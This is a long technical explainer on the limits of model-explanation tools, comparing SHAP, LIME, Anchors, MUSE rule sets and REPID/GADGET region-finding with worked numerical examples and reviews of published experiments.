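Each of these results is correct for the drug model, but each would also be correct for a different model:

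| Tool | Result for the carrier | A different model with the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence on dose | 0 at every dose | $0$ |
| ICE curve for dose | slope of 3 | $3x_1$ |
| LIME, small $\sigma$ | coefficients of 3 and 3 | $3x_1 + 3x_2 - 3$ |
| SHAP | 1.5 and 1.5 | $1.5x_1 + 1.5x_2$ |
| Anchor | "carrier and dose above average" | 3 if both hold, otherwise −3 |

For a non-carrier with a dose two units above average, the drug model's output is −6. The models in the last column give 0, 6, 0, 1.5 and −3.

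In *GRANITE*, Herbinger and colleagues trace such disagreements to how a tool treats interactions and how it treats dependent features. Only the first matters here. Partial dependence averages the interaction away, SHAP splits it between the two features, and the ICE curve shows its full effect. Among carriers alone, the model is $3x_1$ and all three tools would give the dose an effect of 3, so splitting the input space can remove the disagreement.

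### SHAP can credit features that the model did not use

The drug model uses both features for every patient. Many models use different features for different inputs, as a network does when it switches formula at the border of a linear piece. Amoukou and Brunel study a predictor of this kind with six independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0 \\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0 \end{cases}$$

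Take an input with $x_6 = -0.5$. The predictor adds features 1 and 2, and changing feature 3 or 4 would have no effect at all. The SHAP values nevertheless look like this:

| Feature | Value | Role for this input | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | added | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.1 | added | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.8 | ignored | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | ignored | 0.2 |
| 6 | −0.5 | selects the formula | −0.35 |

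Feature 5 gets 0, and the values add up to the output, 0.2. But the two largest positive values go to features that the predictor did not use.

The reason lies in the orders in which SHAP reveals the features. In half of them, feature 3 comes before feature 6. At that point it is still possible that the predictor will use $x_3 + x_4$, so learning that $x_3$ is high raises the expected output. When feature 6 comes first, it rules that formula out and feature 3 changes nothing. The result is

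$$\phi_3 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(x_6 > 0)\,\big(x_3 - \text{average of } x_3\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.8 = 0.2$$

Feature 6 then gets a negative share, which partly offsets what features 3 and 4 had added. This correctly describes how the expected output changes as the facts become known, but it would mislead a doctor who wants to know which facts the model used for her patient.

Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version of this for models that apply a different linear formula in each of several box-shaped regions, assuming independent features. For a feature $j$ that does not itself mark the borders between regions, their result simplifies to

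$$\phi_j = \sum_k R_k\, a_{j,k}\,\big(x_j - \text{average of } x_j\big)$$

Here $a_{j,k}$ is the coefficient of feature $j$ in region $k$. $R_k$ is the probability that the input lies in region $k$ given only the features revealed up to and including $j$, averaged over all orders. In the example, $R_k$ is ¾ for the formula in use and ¼ for the other. More computing power or data cannot remove the second term, because it is part of the exact Shapley value.

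A neural network's regions usually have slanted borders, so the theorem does not apply to them directly, but the same averaging happens. In the depression network, smoking does not affect the score of anyone aged 40 or younger. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are 30 and half are 70, and half of each group smoke. For a 30-year-old smoker, SHAP gives smoking a value of +0.25, towards "depression", because smoking would have raised the score if the patient had been 70.

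SHAP is a local method in that it explains one prediction, but it is not limited to similar inputs. Lundberg and Lee show that a LIME-style regression produces Shapley values if it gives particular weights to altered copies of the input, and these weights do not fall with distance from the original. With four features, a copy that keeps one original value gets the same weight as a copy that keeps three.

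Amoukou and Brunel also measured how often the tools pick out the right features. They left out feature 6 and checked whether the two features with the largest values were the two in use. SHAP was right for 41 per cent of the top two places and LIME for 53 per cent, while random guessing among the five features would get 40 per cent. SHAP's score is surprisingly low because, according to the formula, the features in use get three times the weight of the ignored ones and should fill about 80 per cent of the top places. The unused formula does have an influence, but that alone cannot explain a score close to chance.

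### LIME depends on the width of the neighbourhood

LIME does favour nearby inputs, but somebody has to decide what counts as near. In the drug model, the coefficient for the dose is a compromise between a slope of 3 among carriers and −3 among non-carriers. Carriers and non-carriers are two units apart on the gene feature, so the weights in step 3 give

$$\text{coefficient} = 3 \times \frac{1 - e^{-4/\sigma^2}}{1 + e^{-4/\sigma^2}}$$

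LIME's slope is 2.89 for a width of 1, 1.39 for a width of 2 and 0.37 for a width of 4. As the width grows, it moves from the ICE slope of 3 towards the partial dependence slope of 0.

The default width in the LIME software is ¾√n, where $n$ is the number of features. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) argues that this is too large to be truly local. This default also makes the explanation depend on features that the model ignores. With two features, the width is 1.06 and the formula gives the dose a coefficient of 2.83. If the hospital added 18 features that the model ignored, the width would rise to 3.35 and the coefficient would fall to 0.53.

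A coefficient can also change sign as the neighbourhood widens. The previous section's two-unit network, whose output rises and then falls, has a slope of 1 at $x = 0.5$. A line fitted to all points within 0.5 of that input has the same slope, but within a distance of 1 the slope is 0.53, within 2 it is 0.05, and within 2.5 it is −0.06. Somewhere between 2 and 2.5 the slope is zero, and the feature seems to have no effect. Garreau and von Luxburg showed in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) that the coefficients of a simplified version of LIME can vanish at certain widths, and later proved the same for standard LIME. When Amoukou and Brunel explained a credit risk model trained on German loan records, halving the width reversed the sign of 20 per cent of the coefficients.

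Researchers do not agree on a width. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used 0.1, far below the default for any table. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes a variant called OptiLIME, which searches for a width for each input that balances a good fit against stable results. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but the width it chooses may not match the group of patients the doctor has in mind.

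Taking more samples makes LIME's results less random but does not make a straight line fit a curved model. On four datasets, *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) compared LIME with two other ways of fitting a linear explanation. Both alternatives had a lower error with 100 samples than LIME had with 100,000.

### Where does a local explanation apply?

Even with a well-chosen width, LIME returns a list of coefficients without indicating which other inputs they hold for. The carrier's explanation gives the dose a coefficient of about 3, and the doctor could mistakenly apply this to her next patient, who is not a carrier.

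In *Anchors*, Ribeiro and colleagues make this criticism of LIME, their earlier method, and call the problem "unclear coverage". Their example is a model that judges whether a review is positive. For "This movie is not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive influence, which is correct for that sentence but wrong for one containing "not good". An anchor such as "the review contains 'not' and 'bad'" avoids this mistake because it specifies when the explanation applies.

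The researchers tested how well an explanation of one case helps to predict the model's output for others. They simulated users who applied each explanation to new people in three datasets, on income, re-arrest and loans. Users who applied LIME's explanations to everyone predicted the output correctly in 66 to 81 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset and model. With anchors they were right in 93 to nearly 100 per cent, but an anchor applied on average to only 1 to 29 per cent of people.

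They then asked 26 students to predict a model's outputs, answering "I don't know" when unsure. On the income data, students who had seen one LIME explanation answered 89 per cent of the questions and got 68 per cent of those right, while students who had seen one anchor answered 43 per cent and got all of those right. But on the re-arrest data, both groups were right about 98 per cent of the time, and after a second explanation on the income data, the LIME group was slightly more accurate, at 90 per cent against 87.

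Anchors work less well near the border between two labels, where almost any change reverses the output. The income model gave one man a 57 per cent chance of earning over $50,000, and his anchor needed nine conditions, including his country, race, occupation and education, so it covers hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more useful in such cases, since it indicates which features push the prediction each way.

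A user can also combine several anchors. When a program chose ten anchors that overlapped as little as possible, they covered about half the cases in one of the datasets, compared with about 5 per cent for a single random anchor. This comes closer to describing the model, but the remaining cases may not resemble those covered.

### What the tools are good for

These tools are still useful. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's explanations of a linear model are proportional to the model's true coefficients. They also prove that LIME gives no weight to a feature that the model never uses, apart from sampling noise. This is compatible with Amoukou and Brunel's findings, because their predictor does use features 3 and 4, but not for the input in question. If a tool gives a feature a clearly non-zero value, the model probably uses that feature for some inputs, and knowing this is often enough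 to find mistakes.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME explanations of the same pictures, only three still trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures again without explanations, but the change is large.

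Another test used a model that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right for 94 per cent of the test messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. Its accuracy was 57 per cent on religious web pages collected separately. A version trained without many of these words was right for 89 per cent of the test messages and 69 per cent of the web pages. Most people who compared explanations of the two models chose the second as the better one, despite its lower test score. Online workers with no training in machine learning also improved the original model by marking words to delete, in three rounds that took about 11 minutes in total.

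Garreau and von Luxburg recall a medical case from Caruana and colleagues, in which a model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The likely reason is that hospitals had treated these patients sooner. A few local explanations could have alerted a doctor, who would know that asthma should not lower the predicted risk.

In all of these cases, the user could recognise the mistake from the feature alone, because a model should not use snow to identify a wolf in any image, or a message header to infer anyone's religion. The doctor with the depression model has a harder task, because smoking is a plausible feature for the model to use, and she needs to know for which patients it affects the prediction.

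## How does MUSE describe a model in the regions a user chooses?

MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations) describes a model with a short set of rules, each stated with the group it applies to. A doctor could use it to find out which patients' predictions depend on smoking. The doctor names the features that should define the regions, and a program picks the regions and the rules inside them.

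MUSE grew out of BETA (Black Box Explanations through Transparent Approximations), which the same team presented two years earlier in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju and Caruana, 2017). The rules, the scoring and the search are the same in both.

MUSE uses only a table of existing cases, so impossible patients cannot distort the result as they can in a partial dependence plot. But MUSE also has no information about combinations of features missing from the table.

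### Rules inside regions

The output is a two-level decision set. A decision set is an unordered collection of if-then rules, and in the two-level version each rule sits inside a region. Formally, it is a set of $M$ triples

$$R = \{(q_1, s_1, c_1), \dots, (q_M, s_M, c_M)\}$$

where $q$ is the region condition, $s$ is the inner condition and $c$ is a label. Both $q$ and $s$ consist of one or more simple conditions joined by "and", such as "age ≥ 60 and smoking = no". A rule applies to every patient who meets both $q$ and $s$.

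Suppose the doctor chooses smoking, and the program describes the depression network with three rules:

1. (smoker, does not exercise, depression)
2. (smoker, exercises, healthy)
3. (non-smoker, aged 60 or over, depression)

A patient who matches no rule gets a default label, the one the model gave most often to the unmatched patients in the table. If a patient matches several rules, the rule that agrees with the model most often applies.

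Here are ten invented patients with the labels from the network and from the rules:

| Patient | Age | Smokes | Exercises | Network's label | Rule | Label from the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | yes | no | depression | 1 | depression |
| 2 | 55 | yes | no | depression | 1 | depression |
| 3 | 35 | yes | yes | healthy | 2 | healthy |
| 4 | 62 | yes | yes | depression | 2 | **healthy** |
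| 5 | 61 | no | no | depression | 3 | depression |
| 6 | 68 | no | no | depression | 3 | depression |
| 7 | 75 | no | yes | depression | 3 | depression |
| 8 | 25 | no | yes | healthy | none | healthy |
| 9 | 40 | no | yes | healthy | none | healthy |
| 10 | 33 | no | no | depression | none | **healthy** |

The network labelled two of the three unmatched patients healthy, so "healthy" is the default label. The rules agree with the network on eight of the ten patients, a fidelity of 80 per cent. They disagree on patient 4, because rule 2 doesn't include age, which affects the network's output, and on patient 10, because the default label differs from the network's.

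### Scoring a set of rules

Many sets of rules could describe the same table, so MUSE needs a score to compare them. Three of its measures count patients. Writing $B(x)$ for the model's label for patient $x$, the first two are

$$\text{disagreement}(R) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \big|\{x : x \text{ meets } q_i \text{ and } s_i,\ B(x) \neq c_i\}\big|$$

$$\text{overlap}(R) = \sum_{i \neq j} \big|\{x : x \text{ meets } q_i, s_i, q_j \text{ and } s_j\}\big|$$

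The third, cover, is the number of patients who match at least one rule. For the three rules above, disagreement is 1, overlap is 0 and cover is 7. Patient 10 does not add to the disagreement because no rule applies to her.

The other measures concern how hard the rules are to read. The example has three rules, two regions and six simple conditions, since a region's condition is counted once for each rule inside it. Each $q$ and $s$ is a single simple condition. The last measure counts features that appear in both a region condition and an inner condition. The example has none, because smoking defines the regions while exercise and age appear only inside them.

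The program looks for the rules with the highest value of

$$f(R) = \lambda_1(P - \text{conditions}) + \lambda_2(O - \text{shared features}) + \lambda_3(O' - \text{overlap}) + \lambda_4\,\text{cover} + \lambda_5(F - \text{disagreement})$$

The $\lambda$s are weights, and $P$, $O$, $O'$ and $F$ are large constants meant to keep every term from going below zero. The rules must also stay within three limits, which Lakkaraju and colleagues set in their tests to 20 rules, seven simple conditions in any $q$ or $s$, and five regions.

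Suppose cover and disagreement have a weight of 3 and everything else a weight of 1. The three rules then score 3 × 7 − 3 × 1 − 6 = 12 points more than having no rules at all. Now consider two candidates for a fourth rule:

| Fourth rule | Conditions | Overlap | Cover | Disagreement | Change in score | New fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (non-smoker, under 60, healthy) | +2 | 0 | +3 | +1 | +4 | 80% |
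| (non-smoker, does not exercise, depression) | +2 | +4 | +1 | 0 | −3 | 90% |

The program would choose the first new rule, which changes no labels, over the second, which corrects the label of patient 10. This is partly because the score does not count mistakes made by the default label, and partly because the overlap formula counts each pair of rules in both orders. Patients 5 and 6, who match both rule 3 and the second new rule, therefore lower the score by four points rather than two. A weight above 6 for cover would make the second new rule worth adding. The first does have some value to a reader, because it makes explicit a label that had been assigned only by default.

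### Candidate conditions and the user's choice

MUSE chooses conditions from a list of candidates that it first draws up with Apriori, a standard algorithm for finding combinations that occur often in a table. Apriori starts with the simple conditions that hold for at least a chosen share of rows, joins them into pairs, keeps the pairs that are common enough, and goes on to longer combinations. It can skip most combinations because "smoker and over 60" can never be more common than "smoker" alone. For a feature such as age, somebody has to decide beforehand where to cut the range.

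With a threshold of 40 per cent and age split at 60, the ten patients give six candidates: smoker, non-smoker, exercises, does not exercise, under 60, and 60 or over. No pair of conditions holds for at least four patients, the number the threshold requires. Lakkaraju and colleagues used a threshold of 1 per cent, which allows far more candidates.

MUSE keeps two lists, one of region conditions and one of inner conditions. If the user gives no instructions, both lists contain every candidate condition, and MUSE uses the same score to choose the features that define the regions as it uses for everything else. When the doctor chooses smoking, MUSE removes every region condition that uses another feature and leaves the inner conditions unchanged. The ten-patient example then has two region conditions, six inner conditions and two labels, which makes 24 possible rules instead of 72.

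The doctor therefore chooses features rather than the regions themselves. If she names smoking and exercise, the program may use "smoker", "smoker who exercises" or both as regions, and it may leave out a combination she cares about. The penalty for shared features makes the program less likely to use smoking again inside a region, but it still can.

### The search

Even 24 possible rules allow 2,024 different sets of three. If Apriori found 1,000 candidates for each list, there would be two million possible rules, and the program could not try every set. Finding the best set is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all such problems in a reasonable time. MUSE uses a local search that Lee, Mirrokni and colleagues (2009), in *Non-monotone Submodular Maximization under Matroid and Knapsack Constraints*, designed for a general class of problems:

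1. Start with the single rule that has the highest score.
2. Delete a rule if the score rises without it.
3. Bring in a new rule if the score rises with it. To make room, the program may drop one old rule for each of the three limits.
4. Stop when no deletion or exchange raises the score by more than a tiny fraction.
5. Set the chosen rules aside and repeat the search on the remaining candidates. After four rounds, keep the best of the four results.

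For example, from the three rules above, the program would add (non-smoker, under 60, healthy), for a gain of 4. It would not delete rule 2, even though that rule is wrong for patient 4, because deleting it would lower the score by 1.

The search can be slow. Zhang and Gionis (2020), in *Diverse Rule Sets*, ran the public code for interpretable decision sets, a closely related method that also relies on local search. They could use at most hundreds of candidate rules and got no result on their two largest tables, which had 7,195 and 16,348 rows. They also found the method's seven weights hard to tune. Some of the slowness came from the code, since Filip and Kliegr, in *PyIDS*, report a new version that is up to several orders of magnitude faster.

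### Does the search come within a fifth of the best score?

Lakkaraju and colleagues state that the search is certain to reach about one fifth of the highest possible score. They take this from a theorem by Lee and colleagues, which guarantees a share of at least

$$\frac{1}{k + 2 + \frac{1}{k} + \epsilon}$$

for $k$ limits and an arbitrarily small $\epsilon$. For three limits this is about 0.19. The theorem requires the score to be submodular, meaning that a new rule never adds more to a large set of rules than to a smaller set contained in it. It also requires each limit to be a matroid.

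A limit is a matroid if it allows the empty set, allows every subset of an allowed set, and has the exchange property. The exchange property means that if $A$ and $B$ are both allowed and $B$ has more rules, then some rule in $B$ but not in $A$ can be added to $A$ without breaking the limit. The limit of 20 rules has this property because if $B$ has 15 rules and $A$ has 12, $A$ has room for one more. The limit on length also has the property, because it accepts or rejects each rule on its own.

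The limit on regions does not. Suppose the program may use only one region, and take

$$A = \{(q_1, s_1, c)\}, \qquad B = \{(q_2, s_1, c),\ (q_2, s_2, c)\}$$

Both sets use one region and $B$ has more rules, but adding either rule from $B$ to $A$ would bring in a second region. The same happens with a limit of five if $A$ has one rule in each of five regions and $B$ has six rules in a sixth. In the paper's appendix, the exchange property is checked for the number of rules but only asserted for the other two limits.

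This gap also affects the search. The proof by Lee and colleagues works only if dropping at most one old rule per limit can make room for any new rule. If the program has filled all five regions with two or more rules each, dropping one rule never frees a region. The program can then add a better sixth region only if it first empties one of the five through deletions that each raise the score. The problem doesn't arise if the doctor chooses only smoking, because there are then just two possible regions, fewer than the limit of five.

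The score is not submodular either, because of the way it counts shared features. Adding the rule (under 40, does not exercise, depression) to a set that contains only (smoker, aged 60 or over, depression) brings a one-point penalty, because age then appears in both a region condition and an inner condition. If the set also contains (under 40, exercises, healthy), that penalty already applies, and the new rule does not increase it. The new rule therefore adds more to the score of the larger set. The other terms do not offset this difference, because no patient can match two of these three rules.

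Even a correct proof would promise little, because of the constants in the score. With $a$ region conditions, $b$ inner conditions, $N$ patients and a longest condition of length $W$, they are

$$P = 2Wab, \qquad O = Wab, \qquad O' = N(ab)^2, \qquad F = Nab$$

For the ten patients, these are 24, 12, 1,440 and 120. With the weights used above, an empty set of rules scores 1,836, and no set can score more than 1,866. A fifth of 1,866 is about 373, so the program could return the empty set and still meet the guarantee.

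Lakkaraju and colleagues also call the guarantee the best known for such problems, but *A Tight Combinatorial Algorithm* had already cited a better one, about 0.22 for three matroids, in 2012. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020), a later paper on rule-based explanations, uses the same kind of search but limits only the number of rules, which is a true matroid constraint.

Local search often works well without a guarantee, so MUSE may still find good rules, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

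### Tests against other rule methods

Lakkaraju and colleagues used three collections of records:

| Records | People | Examples of features | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail decisions | 86,152 | age, current offence, criminal history | released, not released |
| School performance | 21,713 | grades, absences, suspensions | graduated on time, delayed, dropped out |
| Depression | 33,458 | smoking, body mass index, family history | depression, healthy |

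The researchers compared MUSE with two methods normally used to build readable models from scratch. Interpretable decision sets (IDS), from *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016), are if-then rules without regions. Bayesian decision lists, from *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (2015), put their rules in order, as "if … else if … else". Every case falls under exactly one rule, but to understand the fifth rule, a reader has to remember that the first four did not apply. To turn both methods into surrogates, the researchers trained them on the black-box model's labels instead of the true outcomes. They also included a version of LIME that used a small decision set in place of each local linear model.

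For a five-layer neural network trained on the depression records, MUSE reached a fidelity of about 80 per cent with an average of 10 simple conditions per rule, while the other methods needed at least 20. MUSE and IDS needed about the same number of rules, so the advantage of the two-level form was shorter rules rather than fewer rules. The researchers found similar patterns on the bail and school records and with other kinds of model.

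Lakkaraju and Caruana had reported a fidelity of about 85 per cent at the same length, also for a five-layer network on the depression records. Neither paper explains the difference.

Twenty rules averaging ten conditions each would contain 200 conditions, which is still a lot to read. The rules in the ten-patient example have two each. The 80 per cent figure is also hard to judge because the paper does not report how often the network gives each label. In the ten-patient example, labelling every patient "depression" would match the network for seven patients, and the three rules with the default label match it for only one more.

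MUSE and IDS both covered 95 to 98 per cent of cases, and only 1 to 2 per cent fell under more than one rule. These figures partly reflect how the researchers tuned the weights. They started each weight at 100 and lowered it step by step, stopping if the rules covered less than 95 per cent of a small held-out sample or if over 5 per cent of the sample fell under more than one rule.

With other settings, cover can be much lower. In *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026) used IDS to predict the true labels in 12 datasets and found that its rules covered only 35 per cent of test cases on average. On a well-known income dataset, the rules covered 6 per cent of cases, yet accuracy was 81 per cent because the default label was usually right. Those rules explained almost nothing about how the labels came about. This test used different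 candidate rules and weights from the MUSE experiments, so it doesn't contradict their figures, but it shows why readers of a decision set need to know its cover as well as its fidelity.

To test the effect of the user's choice, Lakkaraju and colleagues picked features at random 100 times and had MUSE build regions from them. IDS and decision lists don't let a user choose features, so the researchers split the data by every combination of the chosen features' values and ran these methods separately on each part. At the same fidelity, MUSE needed 22 per cent fewer rules than IDS and 38 per cent fewer than decision lists, and its rules were 18 and 26 per cent shorter. Some of this advantage comes from the set-up, because MUSE could merge combinations where the model behaves alike, while the other methods had to describe each one separately.

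Moradi and Samwald (2020) independently tested MUSE in *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets*. They wrote their own version from the published description and used it to explain single predictions. On three tables of data, about income, re-arrest and thyroid disease, its fidelity was between 81 and 88 per cent for three kinds of model. It did better than LIME on the income and re-arrest data and worse on the thyroid data. On three collections of text, its fidelity was 72 to 75 per cent, against 83 to 86 for LIME. Moradi and Samwald attribute the lower scores on text to the candidate conditions, because the most frequent words in a text seldom distinguish one label from another. They were promoting a competing method, which did best on five of the six datasets, but their figures for MUSE on tables are close to the original ones.

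### How well people understood the rules

Lakkaraju and colleagues also ran three small user studies with explanations of the five-layer network. In the first, 33 people each saw an explanation from one of three randomly assigned methods and answered five questions about it. One question described a 65-year-old woman and asked whether the reader could be absolutely sure that she was healthy, and if not, which other conditions would have to hold. In the second, 11 other people answered the same five questions using a version of the MUSE rules whose regions used the features in the question.

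| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| IDS | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Bayesian decision list | 83.7% | 369 seconds |
| MUSE, customised | 98.3% | 78 seconds |

If the 33 people were split evenly, each method received about 55 answers. MUSE and IDS then differ by about three answers, which could easily be chance. MUSE and decision lists differ by about six, which is more suggestive but still uncertain, especially since each person gave five answers and those are not independent. The differences in time are larger, but the paper does not report how much the times varied, and in a group of 11 people, one or two slow readers can shift the average considerably.

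Customisation led to about two more correct answers out of 55 and halved the time. The time saving is the most striking result, and it is plausible because readers could go straight to the right region. However, the researchers had picked the features to suit each question, whereas a doctor would have to know which features to ask for. The researchers also recruited the 11 people as a separate group for this study, rather than randomly selecting half of a larger group.

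The researchers marked an answer as correct if it followed from the explanation, whether or not it was true of the network. Someone who read the three rules for the ten patients and concluded that patient 4 gets the label "healthy" would have been marked correct. The studies therefore measure how readable the rules are. The rules' fidelity limits how accurately a reader can understand the model from them.

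In the third study, 12 people saw explanations from MUSE and LIME and said which they would rather use for questions of this kind. All 12 chose MUSE. If they had picked at random, this would have had a 1 in 4,096 chance of happening, so even this small sample is good evidence of a preference. But the questions were about groups of patients, while LIME explains one prediction at a time, and early trials had shown that people could hardly answer such questions with LIME.

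The preference reversed when Moradi and Samwald asked 20 researchers and postgraduate students to rate explanations of single predictions from 1 to 5. MUSE averaged 1.74, LIME 2.83 and Moradi and Samwald's own method 3.41. For predictions from tabular data alone, MUSE averaged 2.24 and LIME 2.91. Rules about regions seem to suit questions about a group but may be a clumsy way to answer a question about one patient.

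The 2017 paper on BETA reports the same numbers of participants, percentages and times as the first two of these studies, so the two papers describe one set of experiments and are not independent evidence.

### The cases the rules get wrong

With a fidelity of 80 per cent, the rules give a different label from the model for about 6,700 of the 33,458 people in the depression records. The overall figure does not show whether these people are scattered or form a group that the doctor sees every day. In the ten-patient example, rule 2 is wrong for patient 4 and would be wrong for every other smoker over 50 who exercises.

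The program could warn the reader about less reliable rules by printing next to each rule how often it agrees with the model, which the program already calculates to settle conflicts between rules. Rule 1 agrees for both of its patients, rule 3 for all three, and rule 2 for only one of two. With these figures, the doctor would know to be careful with exercising smokers. Moradi and Samwald make the related criticism that decision sets come without any measure of confidence.

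MUSE is especially likely to misdescribe how a model treats small groups. With a threshold of 1 per cent, no rule can include a condition that holds for fewer than 335 people in the depression records. If the network treated patients with a rare illness differently, the rules could not mention that illness, and these patients would get the label of a broader group or the default label.

The rules can also omit a feature that matters. *Incremental XAI* (2024) points out that MUSE may use different features in different regions, which makes the regions hard to compare. In the example, the rules use exercise for smokers and age for non-smokers. A doctor might conclude that exercise does not matter for non-smokers, although exercise determines the network's label for all of them up to the age of 70. This omission is accidental, but someone could also omit a feature deliberately. *How do I fool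 you?* (2019) built on MUSE to generate misleading explanations for a study of user trust.

MUSE assumes that the reader understands the features. Unlike a rule about smoking, a rule about the brightness of one pixel in an X-ray makes no sense to a reader, however well it imitates the model. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest dividing images into larger patches and using those as features, but they did not test this.

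The doctor's choice of features also limits what she can find out. She asked about smoking, and the program could split ages only at 60, so the rules cannot show that the label for exercising smokers changes just after 50. If she had also chosen age as a feature and the program could have split it at 50, "smokers over 50" could have been a separate region, but she would have had to suspect that age mattered before she asked.

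## How can a program find regions in which a model behaves uniformly?

MUSE looks for short rules that reproduce a model's labels. Another family of methods looks for regions in which the effect of each feature is nearly the same from case to case. Inside such a region, one curve per feature, showing its average effect, describes the model well because individual cases differ little from the average. The program also finds the borders of the regions itself, so a doctor who asks how smoking affects the model's output can learn that the effect depends on age.

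### One split by hand

REPID, a method from 2022, finds regions for one feature at a time. It starts from that feature's ICE curves, one for each case:

1. Subtract from each curve its own average, so that every curve is centred on zero.
2. At each value of the feature, measure how far the curves lie from their mean, and add up the squared distances.
3. Try every way of dividing the cases in two by a condition on another feature, and choose the one that leaves the smallest total.
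4. Repeat this within each half until further splits gain little.

The total in step 2 is the spread. For a region $A$ and feature values $v_1, \dots, v_m$, it is

$$R(A) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \sum_{i \in A} \big(h_i(v_k) - \bar{h}_A(v_k)\big)^2$$

where $h_i$ is the centred curve of case $i$ and $\bar{h}_A$ is the mean of the centred curves in $A$.

The drug model $f = 3x_1x_2$ needs only one split. Suppose the records also contain a third feature, $x_3$, which is 1 for patients of one clinic and −1 for patients of another, and which the model ignores. Four patients cover all the combinations:

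| Patient | Gene ($x_2$) | Clinic ($x_3$) | Output at dose −1 | Output at dose 0 | Output at dose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 0 | −3 |

Each curve already averages zero. The mean of the four curves is also zero at every dose, so the spread is 4 × (9 + 0 + 9) = 72. A split on the gene groups identical curves together and reduces the spread to 0. A split on the clinic puts one curve of each kind in each half, so each half has a spread of 36 and the total is still 72. The program therefore splits on the gene, and the doctor sees two lines with slopes of 3 and −3 instead of one flat line.

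Centring matters when another feature shifts whole curves up or down. Suppose the model also added 5 points for patients of the first clinic and subtracted 5 for those of the second. Without centring, the spread would be 372. A split on the clinic would lower it to 72 and a split on the gene only to 300, so the program would choose the clinic, even though the dose has the same effect at both clinics. Centring removes the shifts and brings the spread before any split back to 72.

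### Several features at once

REPID finds different regions for each feature, which makes the results hard to combine. In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger and colleagues generalise it to GADGET, which adds up the spreads of several features and looks for a single set of regions that reduces the total. The user chooses which features' effects to study and which features the program may split on. The two lists can overlap, and both can include every feature.

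In the depression example, the doctor could name smoking as the feature of interest and let the program split on anything. For six patients of different ages, smoking raises the network's score by these amounts:

| Age | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of smoking | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The best single split lies between ages 50 and 60 and removes 86 per cent of the spread. A second split separates the 50-year-old from the younger patients and removes the rest. The program finds both splits without the doctor having to suspect that age matters.

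Herbinger and colleagues prove that enough splits will reduce the spread to zero if the program can split on every feature that interacts with the features of interest. Within each region, the combined effect of the features of interest is then the sum of one curve per feature. Reaching this point may require a separate region for every patient, so in practice the program stops early. In most of their tests, it split again only if the gain was at least 15 or 20 per cent of the gain from the previous split.

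A test of whether GADGET finds real borders used a small neural network trained on 500 artificial data points. The outcome rose by 3 for each unit of the first feature when the second feature was positive, and fell by 3 otherwise. GADGET split the second feature at −0.003, almost exactly at the true border of zero, and this removed 98.6 per cent of the spread in the first feature's effect.

The result was less reliable when the two features were strongly correlated, because ICE curves then include many combinations of values that were absent from the training data. At a correlation of 0.9, GADGET first split on the wrong feature in 9 of 30 runs. This never happened with accumulated local effects (ALE), which measure how the output changes across a short interval of a feature, using only the cases whose values lie in that interval.

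GADGET also works with SHAP values, but it then has to recalculate them after every split. SHAP divides an interaction among all the features involved, so an interaction of three or four features gives each only a small share and is easy to miss. In a test with five true regions, GADGET typically found five with recalculation and stopped at two without it.

With many features, a program may split on one that only seems to interact. Herbinger and colleagues propose a screening procedure, PINT, to prevent this. It shuffles the outcomes among the cases, retrains the model on the shuffled data and measures the spread that arises by chance. After 100 or 200 repetitions, it keeps only the features whose spread in the real model is larger than in about 95 per cent of the models trained on shuffled data. A hospital that cannot retrain a vendor's model could not use PINT on it, but could still run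 GADGET.

### Bike rentals and risk scores

A standard test for these methods is a model that predicts how many bikes people will rent from a city's bike-sharing system in a given hour. The curve of its average predictions over the day combines two different patterns. GADGET split the data into working days and other days. On working days, the hour curve peaks at rush hour and dips around noon and in the afternoon, while on other days the pattern is the opposite. This split removed 88 per cent of the combined spread for the hour and the type of day.

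PINT had detected no interactions between temperature and any other feature. The researchers added temperature anyway, because people may care about the weather more at some hours than at others, and GADGET then split working days by temperature as well. This removed another 15 per cent of the spread for the hour, so a user's knowledge of the subject can still improve the regions.

The second example uses a model trained to predict whether COMPAS, a tool that U.S. courts use and whose workings are secret, would rate a defendant's risk of violent re-offending as high or low. The data were the records of 3,373 African-American and Caucasian defendants. GADGET split the defendants first by age, at about 32, and then by number of prior crimes. Splitting them into these four regions removed 86 per cent of the spread across five features.

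On average, the model predicted a slightly higher risk for African-American than for Caucasian defendants, and for women than for men. These gaps were concentrated in two of the four regions, people over 32 with many prior crimes and younger people with few, and were small in the other two. An auditor who saw only the averages could have dismissed the gaps.

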